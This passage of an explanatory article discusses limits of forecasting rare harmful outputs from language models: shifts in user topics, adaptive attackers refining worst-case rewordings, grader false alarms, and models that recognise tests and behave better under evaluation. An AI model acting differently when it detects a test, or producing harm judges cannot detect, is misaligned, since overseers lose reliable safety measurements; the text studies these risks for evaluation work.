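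A change in what users ask can have the same effect as a large increase in traffic. Suppose all the risky queries concern one topic, and news coverage makes that topic ten times as common. A deployment of 100,000 queries then contains as many risky ones as a million queries did before. In the earlier example, the forecast for the worst query would rise from 1.7% to 6.5%. A developer who monitors topics could correct for this, but not for a use of the model that the test did not include.

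Attackers pose a harder problem because they don't choose queries at random. They try a query, see how the model responds and refine it. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who do not adapt. In one experiment, a tester with a fixed budget used one of two models to generate attacks, drawing queries at random. The researchers used their forecasts to choose the model and were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often.

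The rewording results suggest how much an attacker could gain by searching for the worst version of a request. A random user has a one in 25 chance of hitting on that version, but an attacker who has found it can use it repeatedly. The relevant measure for an attacker is whether at least one attempt succeeds. At 28% per attempt, ten attempts would produce at least one harmful answer 96% of the time. Angell and colleagues note that their estimates could guide such a search, but they did not test one.

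### Graders that make mistakes

When harm is rare, a grader's false alarms distort the estimated rate of harm far more than its misses do. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses. A grader that misses 20% of harmful answers lowers the estimate by 20%. A grader that catches them all but wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 raises the estimate to about 11 times the true rate.

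The extreme value method makes this worse because it uses only the ten highest scores, which tend to belong to queries whose probabilities the grader has overestimated. A person could read the few flagged answers and remove the false alarms. Finding the harmful answers that the grader missed would take much more reading.

Jones and colleagues mostly avoided graders by calculating the probability of a fixed sentence. Their keyword check can raise false alarms, because a refusal can also mention the keyword. Angell and colleagues relied on automated judges throughout and list the judges' errors as a limitation. They add that a capable, misaligned model might produce harmful answers that a judge cannot detect.

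### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better when it recognises that someone is testing it. Neither pair of forecasting experiments tested for this. The multiple-choice questions about power and shutdown seem especially easy to recognise as tests, because they are short, artificial and explicit about the choice at stake.

More test queries of the same kind would not help. Suppose a developer runs 30,000 queries and gets no harmful answers, which appears to show with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful answers is below one in 10,000. If the model recognised 90% of the queries as tests and always behaved well on those, only 3,000 were informative, and they support an upper limit of one in 1,000. The developer usually doesn't know how many the model recognised. Extreme value theory cannot correct for this either, because it extrapolates from the model's behaviour during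 the test.

Jones and colleagues propose applying their method to real traffic after release, by tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far and forecasting how long the deployment can continue at low risk. They expect this to be less vulnerable to changes in what users ask. It could also reduce the problem of test recognition, because nothing in the text reveals a test if a developer re-runs a logged request exactly as the user sent it. Re-running requests is harder with an agent that acts through tools. A developer cannot let each re-run issue another refund, for example, so the tools have to be simulated, and a flaw in the simulation could reveal the test.
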